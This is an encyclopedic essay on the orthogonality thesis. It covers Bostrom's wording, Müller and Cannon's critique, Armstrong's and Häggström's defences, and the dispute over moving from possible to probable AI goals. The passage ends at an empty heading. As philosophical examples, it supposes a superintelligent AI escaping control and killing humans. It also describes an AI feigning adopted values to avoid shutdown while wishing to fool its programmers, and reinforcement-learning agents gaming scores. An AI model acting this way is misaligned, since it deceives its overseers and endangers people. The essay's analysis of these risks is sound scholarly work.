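# The orthogonality thesis: from possible goals to probable goals in superintelligent AI

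## What the orthogonality thesis says and where it enters the risk argument

In the philosophy of artificial intelligence, the orthogonality thesis is roughly the claim that an agent could pursue almost any goal, however intelligent it is, including goals that people find pointless or cruel. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its standard wording in 2012, and it has since served as a premise in arguments that very advanced AI could endanger humanity. The danger depends on which agents people will actually build, but the thesis only covers which agents could exist. Much of the dispute is about how to argue from possible agents to probable ones, and whether anyone ever claimed that the thesis alone justifies that step.

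### Bostrom's wording

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is a means to a final goal, as when someone saves money in order to travel. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Later writers call this instrumental intelligence because it consists in finding good ways to reach a goal, whatever the goal is.

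Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes", and that possible agents can "freely vary" along both. He restates this as the claim that almost any degree of intelligence "could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal". On a graph with intelligence along one axis and goals along the other, each point represents an agent that could exist. One such agent is an AI of enormous ability whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. Another is an AI that calculates decimal places of pi forever.

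Two hedges limit the thesis. "In principle" refers to logical possibility. Bostrom adds in a footnote that the thesis does not imply that even engineers who knew how to build a superintelligent agent would find it easy in practice to give it an arbitrary goal, or one that respects human beings. "More or less" allows for a few odd cases, but it does not rule out wicked goals. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that badly wants to be stupid, and can modify itself, may not stay intelligent for long.

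Bostrom uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean skill at planning. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to anything that will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom doesn't take a side, because the man could still be a superb planner. Similarly, suppose that there are objective moral facts and that nobody can fully understand them without feeling moved to act on them. An agent might still plan brilliantly while lacking whatever faculty full moral understanding requires. Bostrom also doesn't rely on David Hume's view that beliefs never motivate action without some desire. Hume's view would help the thesis, because knowing what is good would not be enough to make an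 agent want it. But it would be enough for the thesis if some agents had standing desires strong enough to override any motivation their beliefs produced.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's reference entry *Orthogonality Thesis* states the thesis as a claim that "there exists at least one possible agent" with the intelligence and the goal in question, so one design anywhere in the space of possible minds is enough to satisfy it. Some designs cannot have certain goals, but this does not refute the thesis, because other designs might. For example, AIXI-tl, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, can care only about functions of its own sensory input, such as a reward signal, so nobody could easily make it care about creating diamonds in the world.

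Writers define the stronger versions of the thesis differently. Yudkowsky's strong form adds that an agent with a strange goal needs no special complication or defect. If aliens paid people a fortune for every paperclip, people would have no particular trouble working out how to make a great many, and an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could reason about it at least as well. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, define the strong thesis as the claim that a pairing of intelligence and goal holds up in any environment, and the weak thesis as the claim that it holds up in at least one. They attack only the strong thesis. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, gives an example of an environment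 where a pairing fails. A more powerful AI tells a paperclip-making AI to adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal. It offers a permanent heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips in return, and threatens to smash the weaker AI and destroy every paperclip it finds if the weaker AI refuses. Obeying yields more paperclips, so the paperclip-making AI gives up its original goal.

### The two-premise argument and its dilemma

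The fullest attempt to write down how orthogonality supports a conclusion about danger comes from two critics, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. In slightly different words, their reconstruction runs:

1. Singularity claim: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans would not be able to control it.
2. Orthogonality thesis: intelligence at any level can go with any goal.
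3. Conclusion: superintelligent AI is an existential risk, meaning that it could bring about the extinction of humanity.

Bostrom's 2014 book defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". The idea behind the singularity claim goes back to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than any human at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so each generation could build a more intelligent one and leave human intelligence far behind. Good added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. The orthogonality thesis makes this condition important, because it implies that a machine could be superintelligent without being wise or kind. If people lost control of such a machine, it could pursue a goal that humans stand in the way of,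 and nobody could stop it.

Müller and Cannon's singularity claim is stronger than many people worried about AI would accept. When they posted their argument for discussion in the forum post *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, a reader objected that most people who fear AI think only that it *could* escape human control. Müller and Cannon replied that they had meant "definitely", but acknowledged that their argument might not need the stronger claim.

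Müller and Cannon's own objection is that the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. The singularity claim seems to need general intelligence, the kind humans have across every domain, but at a much higher level. Bostrom's earlier essay *How Long Before Superintelligence?* lists "general wisdom and social skills" among the fields in which a superintelligence would outdo the best human brains. But the orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence. Müller and Cannon think each premise is true in its own sense of the word, but then the premises concern different things and the conclusion does not follow. General intelligence presumably includes the instrumental kind, but this does not fix the argument, because the thesis would then hold only for that part of a superintelligence.

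Müller and Cannon argue that the orthogonality thesis loses its plausibility if "intelligence" means general intelligence in both premises. People reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the revised ones. Someone raised to count grains of sand could come to see it as a waste of a life, and an intellect far beyond the human one should be able to reconsider its goals in the same way.

If the risk argument uses "intelligence" only in the instrumental sense, the singularity claim is hard to defend. Programs already play chess and Go better than any human, and they threaten nobody, because they represent nothing beyond the board. To become dangerous, a chess program would have to take into account that its electricity supply matters to winning, or that its opponent has a psychology. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general,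 who must keep deciding what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. A machine able to take over the world would need the general's kind of judgment, and Müller and Cannon ask why it would never apply that judgment to its own final goal.

Müller and Cannon illustrate the point with AlphaGo+++, an imaginary and massively improved version of the Go program AlphaGo. For the machine to be dangerous in the way the argument describes, certain thoughts must be accessible to it, such as that it cannot win if somebody turns it off, that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Other thoughts must be inaccessible, such as that some things are more important than winning at Go, that keeping a promise is better than breaking it (other things being equal), and that stabbing the human would hurt and is therefore to be avoided. Müller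 and Cannon list four accessible thoughts and ten inaccessible ones, and can find no principle that would divide them this way.

Häggström and others reply that the machine could entertain every thought on both lists and still not be moved by the moral ones. Müller and Cannon anticipate a similar reply and consider two assumptions that might rescue the argument. The first is that no goal is better than any other, so there would be nothing for reflection to reveal. The second is that a machine might see what is right but have no motivation to do it. They think anyone who relies on either assumption must state it and argue for it, and that the second would make orthogonality superfluous. They acknowledge that there may be a middle way between strictly instrumental and fully general intelligence, that purely instrumental AI could do very serious damage if people designed or used it badly, and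 that they may be wrong.

Their dilemma is about whether a bad goal could survive inside a general intelligence. Suppose it could. The conclusion is still that AI poses a *risk*, and, as Häggström points out while defending the argument, that is a statement about probability. Häggström reads it as a probability above zero and stresses that this need not mean a tiny one: his own estimate for the next hundred years is somewhere near 10%. Neither premise contains a probability that the machine's goal will be a bad one. Some newer versions of the argument fill the gap openly. In the one that Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, takes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, orthogonality is not a premise at all, and the premise about goals is that aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. (A misaligned system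 is one with goals that its developers did not intend or that people would not want.)

### Possible, easy, likely, independent

Four claims are easy to confuse: that an AI with a given level of intelligence and a given goal is possible, that it is easy to build, that somebody will probably build it, and that an AI's level of intelligence is no evidence of what its goal is. The objection that the risk argument infers what is likely from what is merely possible depends on distinguishing these claims.

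Bostrom's wording gives only the possibility claim, which philosophers call a modal claim. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, states the thesis similarly: there is no intrinsic relationship between intelligence and final goals, so training a very capable system "doesn't guarantee" that it will care about human welfare or anything else in particular. One coherent design is enough to establish a claim of this kind, even if nobody builds it or wants to.

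How easy it would be to build an AI with a given goal is an engineering question, and Bostrom says in a footnote that the orthogonality thesis does not settle it. In the same paper, however, he remarks that an AI with a simple goal such as counting sand would be easier to create than one with human-like values, and in the conclusion he calls a superintelligence that cares only about the digits of pi "probably technically easier" to build than one that values human welfare. He may be right, but the claim needs its own argument. Even Yudkowsky's strong form of the thesis does not provide one, because it concerns how hard the finished agent would find it to pursue its goal, not how hard engineers would find it to give the agent that goal and no other.

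A likelihood claim is about how probable it is that the AI people build will have a given kind of goal. That probability depends on more than how easy such an AI would be to make. No manufacturer sells cars without brakes, though they would be easy to make. Factories produce advanced computer chips in huge numbers because customers pay for them, even though the chips are extremely hard to make. Bostrom describes how one might predict a superintelligence's final goals. If its designers are competent, we can expect it to have the goals they intended. If it is made by copying a human brain into software, we can cautiously expect it to have human motives, at least at first, though the copying could corrupt them. Both predictions are based on how the system was made, not on its intelligence, although a more intelligent agent will pursue its goal more resourcefully.

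The word "orthogonal" suggests the independence claim, since statisticians often use it for uncorrelated variables. Bostrom encourages this reading by mentioning "the independence of intelligence and final goals". Sasha Cooper's essay *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses* treats independence as a separate thesis, on which an agent's intelligence carries no information about its motivations. Height and weight illustrate how this differs from the claim that any combination is possible. Almost any adult height can occur with almost any adult weight, but tall people are heavier on average, so height is quite good evidence about weight.

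Careful readers disagree about whether the thesis concerns only which goals a superintelligence could have or also how likely it is to have them. Müller and Cannon write that the thesis is incompatible with a superintelligence being more likely than other intelligent beings to reach a particular ethical insight, which makes sense only if the thesis includes some kind of independence. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung argues that a superintelligence that is very likely but not certain to have good goals is, strictly speaking, compatible with orthogonality, even if it goes against the spirit of the thesis. He adds that it would still undermine the argument for existential risk. Dung is right about the wording, because "could in principle be combined" doesn't specify how often the combination occurs.

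The possibility claim does not imply that the chance of a bad goal is above zero. It covers every design that could exist, and any actual way of building AI can produce only some of them. Similarly, a die with a seven on it is possible, but an ordinary die will never land on seven. Even an outcome that can occur may have probability zero when there are infinitely many outcomes. If a point is picked uniformly at random from a line segment, for example, every exact point has probability zero of being picked, yet one of them is. *More Trouble for Regular Probabilities* describes this as a feature of standard probability theory, though many philosophers have wanted to reserve probability zero for the impossible. The die is the more useful comparison for AI. Someone who knows nothing about how an AI is built may sensibly refuse to put the chance of a bad goal at zero, but their ignorance of the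 process is what justifies the refusal, and the thesis does not determine what the chance is.

The probability of a disastrous goal can vary widely while the orthogonality thesis stays true. Suppose there are two ways of training a superintelligent system, A and B, and each can produce any of ten kinds of final goal. One kind is benign, and the other nine would be disastrous in a machine that nobody could control. Process A produces each kind with probability 10%. Process B produces the benign kind with probability 99.1% and each of the others with probability 0.1%. Both processes are consistent with the thesis, because under either one a superintelligent system can have any of the ten kinds of goal. But the chance of a disastrous goal is 90% under A and 0.9% under B.

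The independence claim would not close that gap. If the percentages stay the same at every level of intelligence, then intelligence and goals are independent under both A and B, yet one process is still a hundred times as dangerous as the other. Now suppose B's weaker systems have the same percentages as A's, and only its most capable ones reach 99.1%. Independence fails, because a system's intelligence is now good evidence about its goal. But the thesis still holds, because all ten goals remain possible at every level.

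Even a 0.9% chance is worrying. If developers ran the original process B a hundred times independently, the chance of getting at least one system with a disastrous goal would be 1 − 0.991<sup>100</sup>, or about 60%. A single run of process A has an even higher chance of producing one.

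## The view that the thesis was only ever about possibility

Defenders of the orthogonality thesis often use it to refute the belief that a sufficiently intelligent AI would automatically be good, whoever built it and however they did it. That belief covers every possible superintelligence, so one possible exception refutes it, however rare such exceptions are. In the same way, mercury alone disproves the claim that all metals are solid at room temperature. On this view, critics are right that we can't infer from the thesis what AI will probably want, but its defenders never claimed that we could.

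### The belief that intelligence brings goodness

Some people do hold this belief, or one close to it. Stuart Armstrong (2013), in *General Purpose Intelligence*, mentions András Kornai, who starts from the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument that all agents must respect one another's rights to freedom and well-being. Mark Waser argues that certain moral systems attract any AI that starts with a few mild constraints. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) cites Bostrom's thesis against a related idea, that wisdom is just intelligence with more computing power and better data, and calls a superintelligence with a corrupt objective "a coherent possibility, not a contradiction in terms". But anyone who thinks that intelligence brings wisdom will reject the thesis, so its defenders have to argue for it.

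Bostrom concludes only that we cannot "blithely assume" that a superintelligence will share the final values people associate with wisdom, such as scientific curiosity, concern for others and humility. His footnote about logical possibility leaves open how hard it would be to install either humane or arbitrary goals, so the thesis alone gives no reason to think that bad goals are more practical than good ones.

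Bostrom also thinks the thesis could survive even if Hume was wrong and some moral beliefs can motivate an agent without any desire. Other desires might override those beliefs, a very intelligent AI might never acquire them, or an AI might be so alien that it has nothing resembling human beliefs and desires. A critic who relies on the motivating power of moral beliefs has to rule out all three possibilities.

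### Armstrong's three steps

Bostrom argued for the thesis only briefly, and Armstrong defended it at length. Armstrong concedes that it is false taken literally, and sets aside goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence or are too complicated for any agent to use. He also drops the idea that intelligence and goals "freely vary", and defends the claim that highly intelligent agents *can exist* with more or less any of the remaining goals. He doesn't need to discuss less intelligent agents, because an agent can always be made less intelligent.

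Armstrong first argues that superintelligent agents with almost any goal could exist in our universe. He begins with AIXI, the ideal agent of which AIXI-tl is a computable version. AIXI maximizes a reward signal, and the mathematics is the same whatever the signal measures. If the signal came from a device that counts paperclips, AIXI would be about as good at getting a high count as any agent could be. No physical computer could run AIXI, so Armstrong imagines a being with the impossible resources AIXI would need. This being designs the best agent for its goal that real hardware could run. The being's impossibility doesn't prevent an agent with that design from existing.

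Armstrong then argues that anyone who rejects this step must accept that there is some goal no efficient physical agent could have. They must also accept that a human society would fail to build an efficient agent with that goal, even if it had a million years, huge resources and the strongest possible motive. Finally, they must accept that a rich society could not achieve the goal by its own efforts, even if a powerful being threatened to destroy it for failing. Armstrong thinks this last claim contradicts everything we know about human nature.

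The step is more convincing about abilities than about final goals. The imagined designer can only find an agent that is possible, and the dispute is over whether such an agent is possible. A society under threat would make paperclips to survive, and would presumably stop once the threat was gone. Armstrong can still say it has the goal of making paperclips, because he counts an agent as having a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points. But this won't persuade a critic who thinks reflective minds give up pointless *final* goals, since the society's final goal is survival, which isn't pointless.

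AIXI raises a similar problem, because it could get a high count by tampering with the counter. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* treats such tampering as a sign that the machine's final goal was always the number and that people had misidentified it. The example therefore supports a narrower range of final goals than Armstrong wants. It is still a counterexample to the idea that intelligent machines are automatically good, because a machine that cares only about a number isn't good.

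The second step is that if humans can build human-level AI, they can give it a very broad range of goals. This is trivially true of designs with a separate, replaceable utility function (a formula that scores outcomes by how much the agent wants them). Armstrong admits that many designs, including neural networks, don't work that way. His better evidence is the variety of human beings. A faithful digital copy of a person's brain would have that person's goals, so people could in principle run an AI with any goal that anyone has ever had. That includes the goals of serial killers, so human-level intelligence does not guarantee goodness.

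Armstrong suggests various tricks for getting beyond the human range of goals. One is to build into the AI a simple program that checks whether the rest of the system is serving the chosen goal and erases that system if it isn't. Another is an "anti-agent" whose only aim is to frustrate the plans of one other agent.

The gunman trick works only as long as the rest of the AI can't disarm the gunman, so it may fail for a much more intelligent system. The brain copy is a sound example, but it shows little about systems that developers train instead of copying from a person. Armstrong says his results do not prove the thesis for agents we could build, though he thinks they make it more likely. For those agents he defends a weaker claim, that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on final goals. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses* criticizes this wording as ambiguous.

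The third step extends the claim to any superintelligence that humans could build, directly or indirectly. Armstrong thinks the thesis looks most vulnerable here, because the process that produces a superintelligence might not be able to reach every goal. He considers two ways the thesis could fail. "Convergence" means that every superintelligence designed by humans would have one of a small set of goals. "Incompleteness" means only that some large categories of goals are out of reach.

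Armstrong argues against convergence by pointing out that designers would resist it. If they want an AI to pursue some goal, and suspect that its goals will drift as it becomes more intelligent, they will try to prevent the drift. Immoral designers would deliberately build an AI that ignored morality. Convergence requires all such attempts to fail, even when the designers expect the drift. Armstrong also repeats a commentator's question about how good a chess computer would have to be at chess before it started feeding the hungry. Müller and Cannon reply, fairly, that a chess computer isn't generally intelligent.

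His argument about oracles is better. An oracle is a superintelligent system that only answers questions, such as what effects a government policy would have. If people could build one, they could connect it to a human-level AI with any goal. The human-level AI would ask what each action would lead to and choose the one that best served its goal, so the two together would amount to a superintelligence with that goal. A cruel dictator could use the oracle in the same way. Anyone who rejects the argument has to say that nobody could build an oracle, even though every superintelligence must be able to predict the consequences of its own actions.

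In a discussion under Armstrong's forum post *Non-orthogonality implies uncontrollable superintelligence* (2012), Wei Dai suggested that the only workable routes to superintelligence might severely limit its goals. People might have to evolve it, for example, or copy the smartest humans into software and let them modify themselves. If oracles could not compete with humans until a superintelligence already existed, they would be possible but too late to matter. Wei Dai also asked whom the thesis was aimed at if it concerned only theoretical possibility, and whether any AI researcher believed that a builder with unlimited computing power and intelligence would still be unable to create AIs with diverse goals. Gewirth's principle does imply something like that, since it applies to all agents. But a milder opponent, who thinks that practical methods will limit an AI's goals, can accept everything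 in Armstrong's first step.

Armstrong acknowledges that his arguments are weaker against incompleteness, and that incompleteness alone would contradict the thesis. But it would not make superintelligence safe unless the goals it ruled out included all the dangerous ones. In comments on Yudkowsky's entry, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano suggests that if some goals are incompatible with high intelligence, human values are more likely to be among them than making paperclips.

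### One possible agent

Yudkowsky's "there exists at least one possible agent" reading seems weak, but the number of possible minds may not be enough to prove it. Yudkowsky presents the argument that if it takes a million bits to specify a mind, there are 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> possible designs, so a claim that *no* mind has some property has that many chances to be false. He warns that this may prove too much, because it works equally well for minds that believe 2 + 2 = 5. A commenter compares minds to integers. There are infinitely many integers, but none has two different prime factorizations.

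He therefore adds arguments specifically about goals. If someone offered Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people, he would refuse it because he doesn't want people to die. In the same way, an AI that wants paperclips would refuse to become an AI that wants something else, because it expects that this would lead to fewer paperclips. The argument does not apply to false beliefs. An agent that thinks the sky is green has a reason to look up and correct itself, but no observation would show a paperclip maximizer that its goal was mistaken by its own standards.

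Yudkowsky hopes the thesis will support the practical claims that people can build a nice AI and that, if they try and fail, the AI won't decide to be nice anyway. He proposes a refinement called "implementation dependence", which holds that the development methods available to humans are varied enough to produce both AIs with the right values and AIs without them. This is still a claim about possibility, but it is more useful than one about all logically possible minds. It would be false if, as Wei Dai worries, every workable method led to the same goals.

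His strong form of the thesis, that a strange goal requires no special defect, is easier to refute than the weak form. Suppose an agent that wants paperclips could keep that goal only if a blind spot stopped it from noticing how pointless paperclips are. An equally well-equipped superintelligence that made paperclips for pay wouldn't need the blind spot, so it might be better at the job. The strong form would then be false, though the weak form could still be true.

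Christiano doubts that anyone should be very confident of even a moderately demanding version of the thesis. Yudkowsky asked him whether a paperclip maximizer could be 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources. Christiano replied that he would call the claim very likely if the required figure were 50%, but that 99% confidence would still be far too high. He thought the only robust argument concerned agents with unlimited computing power, which leaves open how efficient a realistic agent could be. Systems that simply want to spread their influence might have an advantage over systems that must keep all their internal processes working toward some other goal.

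*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* uses "strong" differently, to mean that a pairing of intelligence and goal holds up in every environment. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström consider three kinds of environment. They think the full thesis applies when an AI is by far the most powerful agent, because it has no need to please anyone. If a few other agents are powerful enough to matter, the AI will probably modify its goals somewhat to get better treatment. If there are many equally powerful rivals and a small disadvantage is fatal, it will give up almost all of its original goal, and the survivors may end up with nearly the same goals.

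The changes in goals come from bargaining. Suppose an AI would benefit if Alice cooperated, and promises to reward her afterward. Once she has cooperated, it gains nothing by rewarding her. Alice can see this in advance, so she refuses. If the AI could change itself to want to keep its promises, Alice would cooperate and the AI would be better off by the standard of its original goals. This works only if she can at least partly observe its goals. A more intelligent AI will probably recognize more opportunities of this kind, so its intelligence affects what it ends up wanting.

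These examples count against the strong thesis but not the weak one. The full thesis applies in the environment that matters most for the risk argument, since a superintelligence beyond human control would have little reason to bargain with people. It might have bargained with them earlier, when they could still switch it off. The paper opens with a story in which a weak AI adopts human welfare as part of its goal to avoid being switched off, and keeps it after becoming powerful. But the AI would have preferred to fool its programmers and keep its old goal, so the good outcome depends on how well people can check an AI's actual goals.

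### Whether this escapes the dilemma

Müller and Cannon's dilemma is that the risk argument seems to require general intelligence in one premise and instrumental intelligence in the other. If the orthogonality thesis is only about possibility, a defender can use general intelligence in both, because the thesis then requires only that one agent could be generally intelligent, reflect on its goals and still keep a bad one.

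Müller and Cannon rely on the fact that people sometimes revise their goals. This shows that a general intelligence can change its goals, but they need to show that it must. Many people think hard about their lives and remain cruel. Armstrong's examples of scientists who did evil include Shirō Ishii, who ran the Japanese army's biological warfare unit in the Second World War. Müller and Cannon could answer that such people reason badly about ethics and that a superintelligence would not, so a defender of the orthogonality thesis needs an argument about superintelligence in particular.

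Müller and Cannon list four ways in which an intelligent agent might hold on to its goals: it can't reflect on them, it can but doesn't, it reflects but never revises them, or it revises them but doesn't act on the new ones. Häggström rejects the idea that a superintelligence can't reflect, because it can do whatever humans can. He also rejects the idea that it wouldn't act on its new goals, because an AI's goals are whatever it acts toward. He isn't sure how often it would reflect, but he argues that it would rarely or never revise its final goal. To decide whether preserving ecosystems is a better goal than making paperclips, an agent needs a standard for comparing goals. While it deliberates, its goal is still to make paperclips, so it will choose whichever goal leads to more of them. Except in special cases such as threats and bargains, that is the goal it already has.

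The same reasoning explains why some thoughts seem inaccessible to AlphaGo+++, Müller and Cannon's imaginary Go machine. Häggström says the machine can *consider* the thought that killing all humans has negative utility. Whether it would accept the thought depends on what "utility" means. If it means winning at Go, killing everyone has no negative utility as long as the number of wins stays the same, so an intelligent machine will reject the thought as false. If it means pleasure minus suffering, the machine can accept the thought without being motivated by it.

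The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström replied that a machine that did so would never have had paperclips as its final goal. Its real goal would have been something like making paperclips until it found something worthier. He later admitted that this reply is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a superintelligence can have such a stable final goal, which is what the critics dispute.

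Häggström also says his argument fails if three conditions all hold, which he calls the "Moral Realism Tall Order": objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and any such agent that learns them is compelled to act on them. He is skeptical of this combination but doesn't claim to have refuted it. Even if all three held, humanity might not be safe. If the true morality were to maximize pleasure, a perfectly moral superintelligence might replace human brains with matter arranged to produce pleasure more efficiently.

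In a middle case, reflection leads an AI to one of several stable goals, depending on where it starts. Bostrom's thesis would then be too broad, since most goals would not survive reflection. But the risk argument would still hold if even one of the stable goals were bad.

Dung questions whether the last condition of the Tall Order would help the critics even if philosophers accepted it. He considers a strong form of moral internalism, which says that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it. The critics' argument draws on both internalism and moral realism, which are reasonably popular views. In a 2020 survey of philosophers specializing in the foundations of ethics, about 65% leaned toward realism and about 41% toward internalism, though Dung notes that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

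Dung imagines a professor of ethics who writes excellent papers but feels no motivation to behave morally. Internalists accept that such a person could exist, but deny that the professor's moral judgments are genuine. Likewise, a superintelligence could tell people that killing is wrong and then turn them all into paperclips. Internalism implies that it wasn't making a genuine moral judgment, but that wouldn't make it any less dangerous.

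A critic can answer that this machine has failed to understand something, so it isn't superior to humans in every domain and perhaps shouldn't count as a superintelligence. Yudkowsky replies that a machine that can build structures around stars to collect their energy is dangerous whatever we call it. A better answer for the critic would be that the missing understanding makes the machine worse at planning or science. Dung discusses a similar suggestion by the philosopher Peter Railton, who thinks moral sensitivity may be hard to remove from a highly intelligent system without damaging its other abilities. As Dung observes, Railton does not claim that a superintelligence without moral sensitivity is impossible.

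Critics can also ask why AIs would keep their final goals when people so often change theirs. Dung suggests that our real final goals may be biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. Hunger strikers are a problem for this view, since some starve to death for a cause. He could reply that they still feel hunger and only override it, but then a superintelligence might also be able to override its drive to make paperclips.

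He also suggests that AI systems get their goals in a different way. In reinforcement learning, developers choose a reward function, and training makes the system better at obtaining reward. A very capable system can learn to maximize something as trivial as a video game score, and some have learned to move in circles forever because doing so earned points. Dung takes this as some evidence that goals and abilities are independent in current AI. But this evidence comes from fairly narrow tasks, and he leaves open whether developers could train the full range of a superintelligence's abilities with just any reward function.

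A more recent objection comes from *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), which argues that scenarios in which an AI adopts dangerous instrumental goals are highly unrealistic because they assume an absolute separation between intelligence and values. Evolved intelligence is full of values, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. That may be a good reason to expect some combinations of intelligence and values more than others, but not to think the rest impossible, especially for machines that did not evolve. Bostrom made the same contrast in 2012. He expected an intelligent alien to care about things like food, injury and offspring because it had evolved, but said that an artificial mind need not care about any of them.

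The possibility reading therefore escapes the dilemma, unless something close to the Moral Realism Tall Order is true. None of the critics has shown that a reflective superintelligence with a bad goal is impossible, and Müller and Cannon do not claim to. They can still fairly say that defenders haven't proved it possible, since Armstrong's first step and Häggström's argument both assume part of what they need to prove.

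### Not guaranteed safe

Defenders give up most of the conclusion. If the thesis is only about possibility, and people could not control a superintelligence, it follows only that such a machine might have a disastrous goal and that its intelligence would not guarantee otherwise. Armstrong accepts this. He expects the first advanced AIs to come from particular teams using particular methods to aim at a narrow range of goals, and says the practical relevance of the thesis for those teams is "mainly limited to a warning".

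In a 2016 post on the blog EconLog, the economist Bryan Caplan agreed with Yudkowsky that AIs are not "automatically nice", but called this a flimsy reason to worry because no species is automatically nice, including ours. Caplan thought Yudkowsky's argument needed a different premise, that AIs have "a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice". He found this plausible too, but only because he expected governments to build un-nice AIs on purpose. In his reply, Yudkowsky didn't object to the new premise and asked why it didn't worry Caplan. He agreed that only probabilities matter for another premise, about how quickly AI might become more capable.

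In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney treats the difficulty of giving an AI the right values as a separate premise from orthogonality. He thinks the two premises together suggest that before deploying an AI, we shouldn't be *extremely* confident that training has removed an unwanted tendency. He is unsure whether giving an AI the right values is in fact difficult.

How much the warning matters depends on why someone felt safe. A developer who planned to do no safety work, expecting a sufficiently intelligent machine to work out the right values for itself, can no longer rely on that plan. But if a developer has trained a system carefully and tested its behavior in many situations, the thesis gives no reason to think that the training failed.

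## The charge that the argument slides from possible to likely

People often bring up the orthogonality thesis when somebody doubts that AI is very dangerous. Sasha Cooper complained about this in *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses*, a May 2022 essay for the forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Many of its members work on AI safety or fund it. Cooper accused them of a motte-and-bailey argument, in which someone makes a bold claim, retreats to a modest one when challenged, and later returns to the bold one.

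### Cooper's three theses

The modest claim is that almost any motivation could in theory accompany high intelligence, so AI will not *necessarily* be friendly. A bolder claim is that AI has a substantial chance of being unfriendly, and that people should be cautious until they are very confident it won't be. Cooper finds this plausible but says it is an empirical claim that needs its own evidence. The boldest claim is that intelligence and motivation are almost unrelated, so AI is almost certain to be incompatible with human life.

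Independence alone would not make disaster almost certain. Cooper explains that people reach that claim by adding that only a tiny fraction of all possible goals is compatible with human survival, and then imagining a superintelligence picked at random from the whole range. A commenter on the essay defended something like independence for the intelligent programs among the 2<sup>8,000,000</sup> that fit in a megabyte, but expected most people to answer differently about the programs that developers will actually write. Independence could therefore hold across all intelligent programs of that size and still fail badly for the ones developers write.

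Even the modest claim is ambiguous. It may mean only that nobody knows of a law tying intelligence to particular goals, which is trivially true, or it may be the substantive claim that no such law exists. Cooper points out that any specific formula for gravity would have seemed very improbable to someone guessing at it long before it was discovered.

He still thinks any uncertainty justifies some concern about AI, but that people choosing between causes should give AI less priority the more likely they think it is to turn out well. He also suggests some ways good values might tend to accompany capability, without saying how likely they are. Because the thesis provides almost no information about such questions, he recommends mentioning it "sparingly if at all".

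### Ambiguous sentences in Bostrom and Armstrong

Cooper blames some of the confusion on the statistical sense of "orthogonal". A correlation needs numbers on both axes, and goals have no natural order. Nobody can say whether counting sand is a higher or lower value than calculating pi. To draw Bostrom's graph properly, one would have to score every goal against some standard, such as how well it conforms to a particular moral view. Calling the axes orthogonal would then be a definite statistical claim, which Bostrom never defended.

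Cooper also quotes Bostrom's remark that simple goals would be easier to give an AI than human-like ones, and reads it as asserting a fairly strong relationship between intelligence and goals. This slightly misreads the remark, which is about which goals are easy to install and could be equally true at every level of intelligence. Cooper is also a little unfair in treating Bostrom's discussion of Hume as a weak argument about what is likely. Bostrom was listing ways in which a superintelligence with bad goals might be possible, and only one of them needs to work. But Cooper has a point that these qualifications can get lost when other people repeat the argument. He mentions a popular video by Robert Miles, who explains AI safety to a general audience. Miles calls it a mistake to believe that intelligence and goals are related, and treats the gap between "is" and "ought" as enough to show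 why.

Cooper has a similar complaint about Armstrong's phrase "extremely little constraint". He thinks Armstrong meant that few combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible, but that readers will more naturally take it to mean all combinations are about equally likely. A commenter answered that anyone who reads it that way doesn't know what "constraint" means. The commenter is right about what the phrase means, since a constraint limits what can happen. Cooper replied that a misunderstanding still matters if people act on it.

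Armstrong's conclusion is a better example for Cooper. Armstrong writes that we cannot rely on an agent being moral just because it is superintelligent. Cooper objects that people rely on many things that aren't perfectly certain, such as economic patterns, so the warning sounds like practical advice about a serious danger. Armstrong also writes that if we want to know something about an agent's final goals, "there are no shortcuts" and we have to find out directly what they are. This does go beyond his argument, which was against the view that *all* superintelligences designed by humans would have one of a few goals. That argument leaves room for a very strong tendency. If 99% of superintelligences were benign, knowing that an agent was superintelligent would be an excellent shortcut, though not an infallible one. Cooper doesn't think that either Armstrong or Bostrom meant to mislead anyone.

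### What readers take the thesis to mean

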